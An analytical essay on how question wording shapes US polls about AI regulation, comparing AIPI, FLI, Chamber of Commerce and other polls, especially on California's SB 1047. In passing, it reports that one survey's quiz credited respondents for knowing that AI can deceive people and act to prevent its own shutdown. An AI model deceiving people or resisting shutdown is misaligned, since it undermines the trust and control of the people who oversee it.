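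In another question, AIPI asked whether regulation should focus on weaker but known threats or on unknown but more dangerous ones. It described people who want to start with today's problems as calling the alternative "a fool's errand", and the other side as warning of catastrophe and proposing stringent safety checks before release. Respondents chose the unknown threats over the known ones by 53% to 19%. This is probably the most slanted of the long questions. It makes the first side sound rude. AIPI includes that side's main argument, that AI is already causing problems such as misinformation and bias, but leaves out the further point that rules written for unknown dangers may do nothing about them.

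The AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Toplines* gives the results of a January 2025 poll in which the institute asked 1,228 people two consecutive questions about mandatory cybersecurity standards for AI developers. The first gave only the case in favour, that the standards would protect the technology "from theft by foreign adversaries", and 68% supported them while 9% were opposed. The second set out both cases, including opponents' argument that the standards were burdensome regulation that would deter innovation and make AI less accessible. Support fell to 64% and opposition rose to 15%.

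So the first question was unfair, but this barely affected the result. However, the same people answered both questions, and some may have stuck to their first answer to be consistent. In the same poll, AIPI described the government's AI Safety Institute in flattering terms and then asked whether Congress should make it permanent, without mentioning any criticism. Support was 56% and opposition 12%. A year later, AIPI asked voters in competitive districts about the institute's successor and included the critics' argument that the agency could bring needless bureaucracy and too much government influence. Support was 49% and opposition 23%. Because the agency and the voters polled had also changed, it is impossible to tell how much of the drop came from the arguments.

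The LessWrong reader was a little too kind to the short questions. In the May survey, AIPI asked whether AI progress should be going faster or slower, with no option for "about the same" or "not sure", and 83% said slower. A few questions earlier, AIPI had asked the same people whether it would be a good thing if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed", and 50% agreed, 33% disagreed and 17% weren't sure. Some of the gap is to be expected because stopping is more drastic than slowing, but the 83% must also include many people who are happy with the current pace or have never thought about it.

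### No regulation, guardrails or a ban

In its most quoted kind of question, AIPI asks people which of two policies they prefer. In January 2025 it compared three policies: a temporary ban on building AI systems larger than existing ones, safety mandates for the most advanced models, and no regulation. It asked about every pair, always with a "not sure" option. It used nearly the same options in a January 2026 survey of 2,830 likely voters, reported in its *Generic Toplines* (2026). That survey covered ten competitive districts of the House of Representatives, so it isn't a national poll.

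| Options | January 2025, national | January 2026, ten districts |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards / no regulation / not sure | 73 / 7 / 20 | 81 / 8 / 11 |
| Mandatory safety standards / ban / not sure | 58 / 20 / 22 | 64 / 22 / 14 |
| Ban / no regulation / not sure | 48 / 18 / 34 | 62 / 20 / 18 |

The obvious criticism is that the question produced the 81 to 8 split by pairing a moderate policy with an extreme one. Many people who dislike AI laws would accept voluntary standards, or lawsuits after something goes wrong, but the question offered neither.

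The description of "no regulation" is also confusing. In the 2025 version, "all regulation would fall on users" of AI models, who would be responsible if they used them for illegal activity. AIPI labelled this "No regulation", although punishing people for what they do with a tool, and not the tool's maker, is a form of regulation and a respectable position. By 2026 AIPI had changed the text so that all *responsibility* for illegal activity would fall on users, which fits the label better but sounds even less attractive.

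The other option is described much more favourably. In 2026 AIPI called it "regulatory guardrails" and said that models would have safeguards to stop people from using them to make bioweapons and to stop the models from escaping human control. It mentioned no downsides. Respondents were therefore comparing a policy described as stopping bioweapons with one described as lenient on companies, and 8% chose the second. The 2025 option was stricter, requiring a government oversight board to certify each advanced model before its release, and 73% still preferred it to no regulation.

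Critics tend to miss the benefit of AIPI's asking about all three pairs, which is that readers can see that people prefer safety standards to a ban by about three to one. A group that only wanted frightening numbers would have reported just the last row of the table, where 62% of voters want to ban more powerful AI. That would have been badly misleading, since most of those voters would choose a ban only if the alternative were nothing. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026), which publicised the survey, reported the 81% and left out the 62%.

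The release's headline, "Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails", matches the question reasonably well. (The figure of 81% to 6%, which sometimes appears in place of 81% to 8%, comes from a separate AIPI poll, conducted in February 2026, of eight states with competitive Senate races.) The release's first sentence matches less well. It says that the American public overwhelmingly favours "proactive federal oversight", but AIPI polled only ten districts and eight states, and its guardrails question in the district survey didn't specify who would regulate AI. When AIPI asked the district voters directly, 49% wanted states to be able to set their own rules even if the federal government also regulates AI, and 37% wanted only federal rules.

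AIPI also got majorities without the extreme alternative. Seven questions in the January 2026 survey give both supporters' and critics' arguments, and on these support ran from 49% to 76% and opposition from 10% to 23%. Support was highest for making companies test their most powerful systems before release, even though people had just read that this would "slow innovation and give government too much control". It was lower for reforms that sound less like common sense, such as export controls on AI software and hardware (50%) and reduced liability for companies that volunteer for safety tests (58%). This pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that the questions make people say yes to everything.

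The same survey also contains a false choice. AIPI asked which goal mattered more, keeping powerful AI from America's enemies "and maintaining America's strategic advantage", or giving developers freedom to innovate. The first got 69% and the second 21%. In January 2025 the first option had mentioned only enemies, and it got 52%. Someone who wants American companies to build AI as fast as possible could choose the first option in the 2026 version, because they hope speed will give America a strategic advantage. But the release reports the 69% as voters wanting to keep AI out of the hands of enemies.

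The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) went back to paired options in June 2026. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), it says that voters chose mandatory standards whenever that was an option, and that "no regulation always loses". This is true of the options it offered, but a comparison between mandatory and voluntary standards would be more informative.

### FLI's survey of advanced AI

FLI's survey is the longest of these polls. The firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 adults for it between 29 September and 5 October 2025 and reported the findings in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025).

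Few Americans have a settled opinion about AI that doesn't exist yet, so the survey began by describing it. "Expert-level AI" meant autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled experts at a wide range of tasks, such as diagnosing illness, writing software and teaching university courses. "Superhuman AI" would far exceed the best people at almost everything. Both descriptions ended with a statement that the technology was controversial, with proponents pointing to benefits and critics to risks.

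A preamble like this can heavily bias answers, and one sentence in it is open to criticism. The description of superhuman AI says that many researchers believe it could follow expert-level AI "within months or even weeks", but doesn't mention that many others doubt this. Still, the sentence doesn't seem to have persuaded many respondents, since the report says few of them thought expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI.

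The survey then asked people to rate reasons for and against building each kind of AI, thirteen benefits and twelve risks in all. This part is fair, and FLI included a question about curing diseases even though the answers made its campaign harder. The most popular reason was that expert-level AI might cure diseases, which 83% called a good reason to develop it. No risk got above 66%.

The key question was how companies and governments should develop the technology. Bryson Gillette classed people as "not bought in" if they thought nobody should ever develop it, or that development should wait until someone had confirmed it could be controlled and made safe. This group made up 56% for expert-level AI and 64% for superhuman AI. Bryson Gillette classed people who favoured normal business processes or the fastest possible development as "bought in", and a group in between as "ambiguous".

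The headline on that page, that majorities are "not bought into continued development under current conditions", is accurate. But the 64% for superhuman AI combines the 30% who wanted nobody to develop it with about 34% who would accept it once it was safe. Many people who are excited about AI would also accept it on that condition. It would be wrong to write that 64% of Americans oppose superhuman AI, and repeating the number without the condition gives that impression.

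The executive summary also appears to contain a mistake. It says "just under 1-in-10" people are bought into expert-level AI, but the page describing this group puts it at 17% of adults. If the summary is wrong, it understates the number of FLI's opponents by about half.

Respondents rated several policies separately, so they could support as many as they liked. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven, so at least a third must have supported both. Someone could consistently want a pause first and regulation later. But among people who work in AI, heavily regulated development was the most popular policy and 52% supported *unrestricted* development, so some of them must have supported both. These figures show which policies people find acceptable, not which one they would choose, and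 they may include some people who agree with whatever they are asked.

The most questionable claim in Bryson Gillette's report is that people who know more about AI want stronger regulation. Bryson Gillette measured knowledge with a quiz about what AI can already do. Respondents earned some points for knowing that AI can translate or recommend films, and others for knowing that it can deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown. The answers about deception and shutdown may well be right, but they are also among the main reasons for worrying about AI, so the quiz will partly sort people by how worried they are. Bryson Gillette describes the high scorers as having "a healthy skepticism".

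Other measures of knowledge show the opposite pattern. People who were unconvinced by expert-level AI were more likely than average to say they knew little or nothing about it, and 30% of them had never used AI tools. The summary does report that frequent users, tech workers and self-described experts were more open to involving tech companies, and that their views were closer to those of low scorers. A careful headline would give the fairly unsurprising finding that people who believe AI can deceive them want more regulation.

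### Rewriting the guardrails question

The question behind the 81% is probably the one that most needs rewriting. A fairer version might go like this:

> Some people want a law that makes the companies building the most powerful AI systems test them for dangerous abilities before release. Others want companies to decide for themselves what to test, while courts and existing laws deal with any harm. Supporters of the law say it would help keep AI under human control and stop criminals from using it to make weapons. Opponents say it would delay useful products, favour companies that can afford the paperwork and help China catch up. Which is closer to your view, or are you not sure?

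The largest change is to the alternative, which was "no regulation" and is now voluntary testing plus existing law. More people would accept that, so support for the law should fall. Dropping the statement that users would carry all the responsibility should also lower support, because it makes the alternative more acceptable. Removing the word "guardrails" should lower support too, though probably by less, since few people oppose guardrails.

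This wording moves the mention of bioweapons from the description of the policy to the supporters' argument, and adds a reply from opponents. Both changes should reduce support. The reply mentions China, and another pollster, America's New Majority Project, found that people can become less keen on restrictions when they consider that China might take the lead in AI, although most still preferred policies that limit rapid development.

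The new version also says that the law would apply to companies building the most powerful systems. This change should have the opposite effect from the others, because it may reassure people who worry about small businesses. The order of the two options could shift answers either way, so the pollster should swap them for half the sample.

Asking the question early would also help. In the 2026 toplines, it comes after questions about foreign adversaries, cyberattacks and bioweapons. If people answered in that order, they had already spent several minutes thinking about what could go wrong, and asking it first would probably lower support for the law.

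A pollster could avoid disputes over the arguments in a question by leaving them out. In a question of its own, YouGov asks only how much AI should be regulated, and "have no change in regulation" is one of the answers. This avoids giving respondents an extreme alternative, but legislators can't learn from the results which rules people want.

AIPI's own question about compulsory safety tests, which got 76% to 10% in the ten districts, is fairly close to the rewritten version. It describes a specific requirement, gives both sides and includes a "not sure" option. A stricter editor would still change the wording, because the supporters in the question warn of "dangerous AI systems" and "unsafe American technology", while the opponents raise only innovation and government control. Even if those changes halved the proposal's 66-point lead, it would still be 33 points ahead.

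## What happened when both sides polled the same California bill?

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models, those costing more than $100 million to train, to test them for catastrophic dangers and write safety plans. According to The American Prospect, California's attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused harm or imminently threatened public safety if the developer had ignored its safety plan or the plan fell short of industry best practice.

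The legislature passed the bill in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Campaigners on both sides polled voters about it within a few months of each other, so these polls are the best available test of how much a funder's views affect a poll on AI. Two of the bill's official co-sponsors paid for polls: the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, through its lobbying arm, and Economic Security Project Action, a progressive group. AIPI ran three polls. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, commissioned one. In September AIPI ran another jointly with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, and three universities asked about the bill in a general election survey.

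| Sponsor | Dates (2024) | Sample | Choices besides support and oppose | Support | Oppose | Net support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | 18–22 May | 800 likely voters | Not published | 77 | at most 23 | at least +54 |
| AIPI | 9 July | 1,000 voters | Not sure | 59 | 20 | +39 |
| AIPI | 4–5 August | 1,000 voters | Not sure | 65 | 25 | +40 |
| California Chamber of Commerce | 9–12 August | 1,005 likely voters | Neutral | 28 | 46 | −18 |
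| AIPI | Late August | California voters | Not sure | 70 | at most 30 | at least +40 |
| Economic Security Project Action: support the bill? | 11–13 September | 1,136 registered voters, whole US | Not sure | 78 | 12 | +66 |
| Economic Security Project Action: should Newsom sign it? | 11–13 September | Same people | None | 80 | 20 | +60 |
| AIPI with Dean Ball | 13–14 September | 1,018 likely voters | Not sure | 62 | 25 | +37 |
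| Three universities | 12–25 September | 1,685 likely voters | Undecided | 57 | 15 | +42 |

Published summaries of the May and late-August polls give only the level of support, so the table shows the maximum possible opposition for those polls.

Opponents outnumbered supporters only in the Chamber's poll. Even in that poll, 28% of respondents supported the bill after reading nothing good about it. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that "literally no one wants this", which *Californians Want Controls on AI* (Lovely, 2024) attributes to prominent opponents of the bill.

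### The Chamber's question

The polling firm Bold Decision ran the Chamber's survey online. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) gives the full wording. Respondents read that the bill would create a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed", and that "small startup companies" could have to pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" for failing to carry out "orders from state bureaucrats". They also read that some people thought "burdensome regulations like SB 1047" could drive companies, investment and jobs out of California. Bold Decision then asked for their view of the bill "given everything you just read".

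Bold Decision's description of the bill left out the safety tests and every danger they were meant to find. Someone who knew only this description would not know why anyone had proposed the bill.

The phrase about small startups is the worst part. The bill applied only to developers spending more than $100 million to train a model, which The American Prospect reports was more than the estimated cost of any model then known. A company that can spend that much on one model isn't a small startup. The final version also covered companies that spent more than $10 million adapting such a model, which a well-funded startup might do but a small one couldn't.

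The Chamber had a better case on the state agency. When Bold Decision ran the Chamber's poll, the bill would have created a state Frontier Model Division. The poll's wording, that the division would "determine how AI models can be developed", makes it sound as if officials would design the models. AIPI's July poll described the division as overseeing "developer compliance with AI safety requirements", and 53% of respondents supported it while 13% opposed it. On 15 August, three days after the Chamber's interviews ended, Wiener amended the bill to remove the division, though the final version still had a supervisory board. The Chamber promoted its poll just before the final votes at the end of August, when the agency described in its question was no longer in the bill.

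The question just before this one in Rosenblatt's memo is also slanted. It says that "experts" estimate AI could bring California, a state of about 39 million people, $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs in five years. It then asks how important it is for the state to lead the AI industry, and 80% said it was very or somewhat important. If Bold Decision asked the questions in the order it numbered them, people read about 11 million new jobs just before they read that SB 1047 might drive jobs away.

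Scott Wiener, the bill's author, called the question "the most over the top, manipulative push poll question I've ever seen" and said it described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". Speaking for the Chamber, Denise Davis told The American Prospect that the question came directly from language in the bill, and highlighted the text on financial penalties.

The Chamber's reply is weak. The bill did contain penalties, but the Chamber described the fines without mentioning the threshold that determined who could have to pay them. A bill's text also wouldn't describe its own enforcers as "bureaucrats" or include the claim that "some say" it is burdensome.

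Wiener was still wrong, in the strict sense, to call the survey a push poll. Bold Decision interviewed about a thousand people and the Chamber published the percentages, although it gave the headline result to Politico's California newsletter before releasing the full results. The survey was more like the tobacco industry's message test in Texas, except that Bold Decision published only an "after" figure, which the Chamber presented as what Californians thought.

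Rosenblatt's summary makes the result sound even stronger by saying that voters "express great concern" that laws such as SB 1047 may hamper innovation and hurt jobs. In the five questions in the memo, Bold Decision never asked voters how concerned they were about this. It told them that some people were concerned, and then asked about the bill.

One of the Chamber's questions was fair. When asked whether policies for safe AI are best addressed at a federal or a state level, 51% of respondents chose federal, 25% chose state, and 24% didn't know. This result is a problem for supporters of a state law, though it doesn't show what people would want if Congress did nothing.

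### The supporters' questions

The bill's co-sponsors made the opposite mistake. *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), which David Binder Research conducted for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, described the bill as requiring companies to test their most powerful systems before release. If a test showed that a system could be used to shut down the power grid or create biological weapons, for example, the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards". The description included no objection to the bill and didn't mention its cost. Hardly anyone wants a company to find such a danger and do nothing about it, so it isn't surprising that 77% were in favour.

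This description is much more accurate than the Chamber's. Its main error is referring to "California companies", when the bill would have covered any company doing business in the state. That matters a little, because one of the opponents' main arguments was that companies would leave California, and leaving wouldn't have exempted them if they still wanted Californian customers. But the question gives only one side, and few of the other polls' questions were as one-sided. David Binder Research picked its respondents from the voter file and reached them by mobile phone, landline and online, so the May poll probably had a better sample than the polls that relied on web panels.

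In September, Economic Security Project Action used almost the same description in a YouGov survey, and 78% supported the bill, 12% opposed it and 10% weren't sure (*Registered Voter Omnibus*, 2024). YouGov then asked whether Newsom should sign or reject the bill, apparently without a "not sure" option, and 80% chose sign and 20% chose reject.

Leaving out "not sure" is bad practice, but here it didn't help the sponsor. Between the two questions, support rose by 2 points and opposition by 8, so net support fell from +66 to +60. Most undecided respondents seem to have opposed the bill when they had to pick a side. The description did help the sponsor, as did a headline that used the rounder number.

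The sample was also national, as Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) states. The release adds that the results "echo" the May poll of Californians, which is to be expected because the two pollsters used nearly the same words. It also cites a Latino Community Foundation poll in which 75% of California's Latino voters supported the bill.

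In the same release, Teri Olle, who directs the group's California arm, says the polling shows "the vast majority of the public doesn't trust Big Tech to regulate themselves". None of YouGov's published questions is about trust. The evidence for her claim comes from the May poll, in which 66% distrusted AI companies to focus adequately on safety, a figure rounded up in the release to "over two-thirds". Three weeks earlier, Olle had called the Chamber's poll "questionable at best and devious at worst". She was right about the Chamber's question, but her own side's question would also fail a test that required arguments for and against the bill.

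The co-sponsors kept citing their most favorable poll result after the veto. *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces a statement that lists "77% of California voters" among the bill's supporters. The joint poll, which included arguments from both sides, had already put support at 62%.

The AI Policy Institute's polls were more balanced than the Chamber's. Its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) has the wording from July, which gives supporters 47 words and opponents 55. Supporters warn of cyberattacks and biological weapons, while opponents warn of red tape, companies leaving California, and harm to small and open-source developers. A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill told The American Prospect that the institute's late-August poll "at least attempts to present balanced arguments", and called the Chamber's question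 "really badly biased".

AIPI's question still has two faults. In its wording, opponents accuse supporters of "fear mongering" while supporters make no accusations, which makes the opponents sound less reasonable. The more serious fault is that its description of the bill omits the Frontier Model Division and the state's ability to act before any harm had occurred. AIPI told people that the bill would require safety tests and create liability if a model caused catastrophic harm and its developer hadn't taken appropriate precautions.

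The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) knew that enforcement before harm was controversial, because it polled on the issue in early August. The AI company Anthropic had proposed that the bill hold companies liable only after a catastrophe. AIPI reported that 17% of respondents agreed with Anthropic, while 69% wanted the bill to enforce safety standards before any harm. Leaving this enforcement out of the July question may therefore not have cost the opponents much support, but it meant that the question described a bill closer to the one Anthropic wanted than to the one Wiener had written.

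AIPI's Daniel Colson called the August results an "undeniable public mandate" for the version of the bill that "tech companies haven't gotten their hands on". This is too strong. Among other things, AIPI had asked whether whistleblower protections should cover contractors and whether companies could redact parts of their safety protocols. Most respondents had probably never thought about either question, so their answers may be sensible first reactions but don't amount to a mandate.

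The Future of Life Institute also overstated the result when it published AIPI's July poll. Its *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024) describes 59% support and 20% opposition as "broad and overwhelming support". That is a large lead, but two in five voters did not support the bill.

### The joint poll, question by question

By September, as Lovely wrote, opponents had dismissed the favourable polls as biased because groups sympathetic to the bill had commissioned or conducted them. According to the AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, the joint poll followed this criticism of earlier research. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author favoured the bill, instead describes the joint poll as the supporters' response to the Chamber's poll. It calls the project an adversarial collaboration, meaning a study that people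 who disagree design together.

Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, developed the questions and their wording with Colson. AIPI did not explain how they settled disagreements, who wrote the first draft, or whether either man could veto a question. Ball doesn't seem to have published his own account of the poll, so the evidence that he found the wording fair comes from the other side's press release, though he would presumably have objected if it had misrepresented him. After the bill's veto, in a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he warned AI safety supporters against joining a broader anti-technology coalition, but conceded that "given public sentiment about AI" it might be their easiest path. Although he wasn't discussing the poll, this suggests he didn't think pollsters had invented the public's worries.

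The first question was about the bill itself and described it less flatteringly than AIPI did. People read that developers of large models would have to implement safety protocols, conduct audits and certify compliance. They also read that the bill would create "a new state board to regulate these AI models" and let the attorney general bring civil actions. This description sounds more bureaucratic than AIPI's phrase "appropriate precautions."

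The poll then gave each side's arguments, starting with the opponents'. Opponents said the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI, which they considered essential for competition, innovation and even safety research. Supporters made the same points about cyberattacks and biological weapons as in July. The two sides' arguments were about the same length, and neither side accused the other of fear mongering. In response, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Among Republicans, 53% supported it.

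The question still isn't perfectly balanced. Biological weapons are easier to picture than "centralization of power", and people who had never heard of open-source AI may not have seen why harming it would matter. The Chamber's favourite argument, that companies would take jobs elsewhere, is missing. Ball may have thought the open-source argument was better, or cared about it more.

In the second question, people said whose arguments they agreed with. The opponents now had three arguments: that the bill could concentrate power, that AI laws should focus on current harms, and that the federal government should deal with long-term risks. Supporters were favored by 54% of people and opponents by 28%.

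The third question named supporters and critics of the bill. The supporters included Elon Musk, a large trade union, most state legislators, the Los Angeles Times, and two pioneers of AI research, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The critics included former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, San Francisco mayor London Breed, academics, civil society groups, startups and investors. Among respondents, the lead for the bill narrowed to 48% against 33%, with 19% unsure.

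The names may have changed people's minds, and the party breakdown gives some support to this. Among Democrats, the share siding with the bill's supporters fell from 68% to 50% when the third question named Pelosi as a critic and Musk as a supporter. Among Republicans, it fell only from 53% to 47%. But the third question also gave critics a new argument, that vague and burdensome rules would especially hurt startups and small companies. This is a milder and more accurate version of the Chamber's point, and it may also have lowered support.

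The list of critics also favored the bill's opponents. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, but AIPI's summary of the question doesn't include them among the critics. Two-thirds of voters distrust AI companies on safety, so naming these companies would probably have made the opposition less persuasive.

Two more questions dealt with the disagreement behind the bill. More people worried about bad actors using AI (54%) than about big technology companies concentrating power through closed models (31%), so Ball's main argument was less popular. If Congress didn't act, 47% wanted California to take the lead, while 34% thought only the federal government should regulate AI. In the Chamber's poll, twice as many people had preferred federal policy as state policy. Both results could be right, because many people would prefer a national law, with a state law as their second choice.

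### How far apart were the polls?

Net support was +39 in AIPI's July poll, +37 in the joint poll and −18 in the Chamber's. The margin of error on a net figure is wider than on a single percentage, because support and opposition can both be off. For a simple random sample of *n* people, in which a share *s* support the bill and a share *o* oppose it, the margin is

1.96 × √((*s* + *o* − (*s* − *o*)²) / *n*)

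The calculated margin of error is about 5 points for each of the three polls and a little over 7 for the difference between any two. The true margins are wider because the samples came from web panels and needed weighting. Chance could easily explain the 2-point gap between AIPI's July poll and the joint poll, but not the 55-point gap between the joint poll and the Chamber's.

Compared with the July poll, a critic's involvement made almost no difference to AIPI's result, but that is the most favorable comparison for AIPI. Its late-August poll was closer in time to the joint poll and found 70% support. Given margins of error of 4.2 and 3.5 points, the fall from 70% to 62% is probably more than chance, and Ball's wording is a likely reason for it. Ball's involvement may have lowered measured support by up to about 8 points, far less than was needed to turn the majority into a minority.

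Most of the 58-point gap between the Chamber's result and the net support of +40 in AIPI's early-August poll must come from what people read before they answered. The gap is also hard to explain by timing, because AIPI's poll finished only four days before the Chamber's began, when the bill hadn't yet been amended, and public opinion about an obscure bill does not swing that far in a week. The different answer choices can't account for it either. If all of the 26% who told Bold Decision they were neutral had supported the bill, the result would have been 54% to 46%, or +8, still 32 points below AIPI's.

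How far off each side's polls look depends on which joint question is the benchmark, so it would be wrong to conclude that only the Chamber's question was biased. Against the first joint question, which gave a lead of 37 points, AIPI's early-August poll is 3 points off, Economic Security Project Action's is 29 off, and the Chamber's is 55 off. The third joint question, which included famous names and a longer case against the bill, gave a lead of only 15 points. Against that question, AIPI's poll is 25 points off, the Chamber's is 33 off, and Economic Security Project Action's is 51 off.

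The first question is probably the better benchmark because it is about the bill itself. The third is about which group people side with, and naming Pelosi gives them no information about the bill's contents. An independent September survey by the University of Southern California (USC) and two California State campuses came close to the first question's result, with 56.9% in favour, 14.7% against and the rest undecided. USC's summary describes the bill in favourable terms, as requiring developers of advanced models "to adopt safety measures". But the universities were not campaigning on AI, and their net figure (+42) was slightly higher than AIPI's.

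The universities' poll also shows why net support is more useful here than the headline percentage. Support was lower than in AIPI's poll, at 57% compared with 65%, but only because more people were undecided. The share opposed was also lower. Between AIPI's July and early-August polls, support rose by 6 points and opposition by 5, so net support rose by only 1. Lovely wrote that majorities for the bill rose over time, but for those two polls it would be more accurate to say that fewer people were unsure.

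### What the comparison leaves open

The polls covered different versions of the bill. The May, July and early-August polls, like the Chamber's, came before the amendments of 15 August, and the joint poll came after them. Wiener made the amendments to meet objections from industry, so if they had any effect on the later polls, they should have raised support for the bill. But voters who read a four-line summary are unlikely to have noticed the changes.

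The polls also sampled different populations. Economic Security Project Action polled the whole country, where people had less reason to worry about jobs leaving California. Some pollsters interviewed likely voters and others interviewed voters in general. "Neutral" is also not the same answer as "not sure", since neutral people have weighed the arguments and found them equally good, while people who are not sure didn't follow the question.

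Ball's agreement is valuable, but he didn't represent the Chamber, the venture capital firms that lobbied against the bill, or the big AI companies, and any of them might have asked for different arguments. There is some evidence that different arguments wouldn't have changed the results much. Net support was nearly the same in AIPI's July question, which used the arguments about red tape and companies leaving, and the joint poll's first question, which used the one about open source and concentrated power. But neither question combined all these arguments, and in the joint poll the supporters' lead shrank as the case against the bill got longer.

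Few voters had probably heard of SB 1047 before a pollster described it to them, and this is the hardest limitation to get around. The Chamber's poll found that 87% had heard a lot or some about AI, but neither its published questions nor AIPI's July questionnaire included a question about whether people had heard of the bill. The July poll does give some idea of how firm people's views were. At the start, 59% supported the bill and 22% were unsure. After ten questions about the bill and its provisions, AIPI asked whether state legislators should vote for it, without repeating the arguments, and 47% said they should, 15% said they shouldn't and 38% weren't sure. In the same poll, 47% said that a representative's support for the bill would make no difference to their vote.

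A few questions later, AIPI asked the same people whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, this time with no "not sure" option. Now 60% called it "just right" and 25% said it didn't go far enough. Many of them must have been people who couldn't say minutes earlier whether it should pass.

Californians' general support for safety rules seems firmer than their view of this bill. Carnegie California (2025) surveyed 1,601 Californian adults the following summer, long after the campaign had ended, and found that they wanted government to require safety tests of the most advanced systems and detailed plans for preventing harm, with only a small gap between the parties. Both requirements were among the main ideas in SB 1047.

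Neither side seems to have run a split-sample experiment, which would have shown how much the wording mattered. They could have given a third of one sample the Chamber's question, a third AIPI's, and a third the question Colson and Ball wrote together.

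## How far does wording move answers about AI?

The polls on SB 1047 suggest that a heavily slanted question can turn a majority into a minority. Most polls about AI have milder faults, such as a missing counterargument, and several studies indicate roughly how much those faults change answers.

### The pause question

In April 2023 Rethink Priorities, a think tank with close ties to effective altruism, asked a partly reworded version of a YouGov question about pausing AI research. It says it paid for the poll itself, though Open Philanthropy has been one of its funders. If it had wanted the largest possible majority for a pause, it could have copied YouGov's question exactly.

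YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults on 3 April whether they would support or oppose "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development", which an open letter had recently called for. It first told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, citing fears of "profound risks to society and humanity", and it gave no reason to oppose a pause.

Elsey and Moss (2023), who ran the new poll, describe their changes in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*. Their question said that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter instead of giving a figure like 1,000, which might hint at the expected answer. It also briefly gave the opposing view of "other technology leaders". Among 2,444 adults, 51% supported a pause, compared with 69% in YouGov's poll.

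A better test suggests that the fairer wording does not explain the 18-point drop in support for a pause. On 7–11 April, between those two polls, YouGov surveyed another 1,000 people and randomly assigned each person one of three wordings.

| Date (2023) and wording | Support | Oppose | Net support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April: the letter and its fears | 69 | 13 | +56 |
| 7–11 April: no mention of the letter | 57 | 22 | +35 |
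| 7–11 April: the letter and its fears | 61 | 19 | +42 |
| 7–11 April: the letter, its fears and its critics | 60 | 20 | +40 |
| 14 April: "some" leaders, and other leaders' view | 51 | 25 | +26 |

In the version with critics, people read that the letter overstated the risks and threatened research that could bring enormous benefits. This made almost no difference to their answers. Only about 330 people saw each wording, so the margin of error on the difference between any two is about 7 points. The test can't distinguish a 4-point effect from no effect, but it would probably have detected an 18-point effect.

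Support under the original wording fell 8 points in about a week. By then, YouGov was asking the question after several others about human extinction, which if anything should have raised support. It had also polled adult citizens instead of all adults, and the letter was no longer fresh news. Those changes seem to have mattered more than whether people heard from the critics.

Part of the remaining gap may come from the sample. Elsey and Moss recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and used a statistical model to make the answers represent the country. They also offered a neutral option, which 20% chose. About as many people were unsure in YouGov's version with critics, which limited the effect of the neutral option. Among people who took a side, 75% supported the pause in YouGov's version and 67% in Elsey and Moss's.

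Elsey and Moss also borrowed a Monmouth University question on whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Monmouth found 55% in favour and 41% against in January 2023. Elsey and Moss used very similar wording in April and found 70% in favour and 21% against, so net support was 35 points higher. Even a large gap between two polls is therefore weak evidence of a slanted question when the pollsters used different samples months apart.

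### "Concerned" and "worried"

Pollsters get very different numbers on human extinction, mostly because they ask different questions. The first two figures below come from YouGov's poll of 7–11 April 2023, and the others from Elsey and Moss a few days later.

| What people said | Share |
|---|---|
| At least somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| AI is at least somewhat likely to end the human race (no time limit) | 44% |
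| AI is at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years | 22% |
| AI is at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years | 9% |
| AI is the most likely cause of human extinction | 4% |

Without using slanted questions, campaigners on opposite sides could truthfully report either that nearly half of Americans are concerned about extinction from AI or that 4% think AI is the most likely cause of extinction.

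"Somewhat concerned" is also a low bar. In the same YouGov poll, 25% of people were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity. Naming a cause seems to raise concern too. In the poll, 43% were concerned about human extinction in general, but 66% were concerned about extinction from nuclear weapons. Taken literally, these answers make little sense, since anyone who fears extinction from nuclear weapons should also fear extinction in general. When Elsey and Moss asked how much people worried in daily life about AI's negative effects, 72% said only a little or not at all.

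Yet the answers to YouGov's own question hardly changed when the context did. In its first poll, the question about concern followed one that mentioned the letter's "profound risks". After criticism on social media, YouGov put the concern question before the pause question in the second poll and also asked about eight other possible causes of extinction. Concern was 46% in both polls. Even a stable result can mislead readers who take "somewhat concerned" to mean "afraid".

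### What people picture when they hear "AI"

People may also have different things in mind when they answer. Second Raven's newsletter article *What Do People Really Think About AI?* describes a survey of 500 American adults on 30 October 2025. Half agreed with a statement borrowed from the polling company Ipsos, that products and services using AI "have more benefits than drawbacks", and 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked people what they had been thinking of.

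Most respondents had pictured chatbots such as ChatGPT or Gemini, while others had thought of search algorithms, fitness trackers, medical tools or something futuristic. They differed more in whose benefits they had considered. Among people who thought only about effects on individuals, such as saving time at work, 62% agreed with the statement and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who mentioned effects on society, such as job losses and surveillance, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

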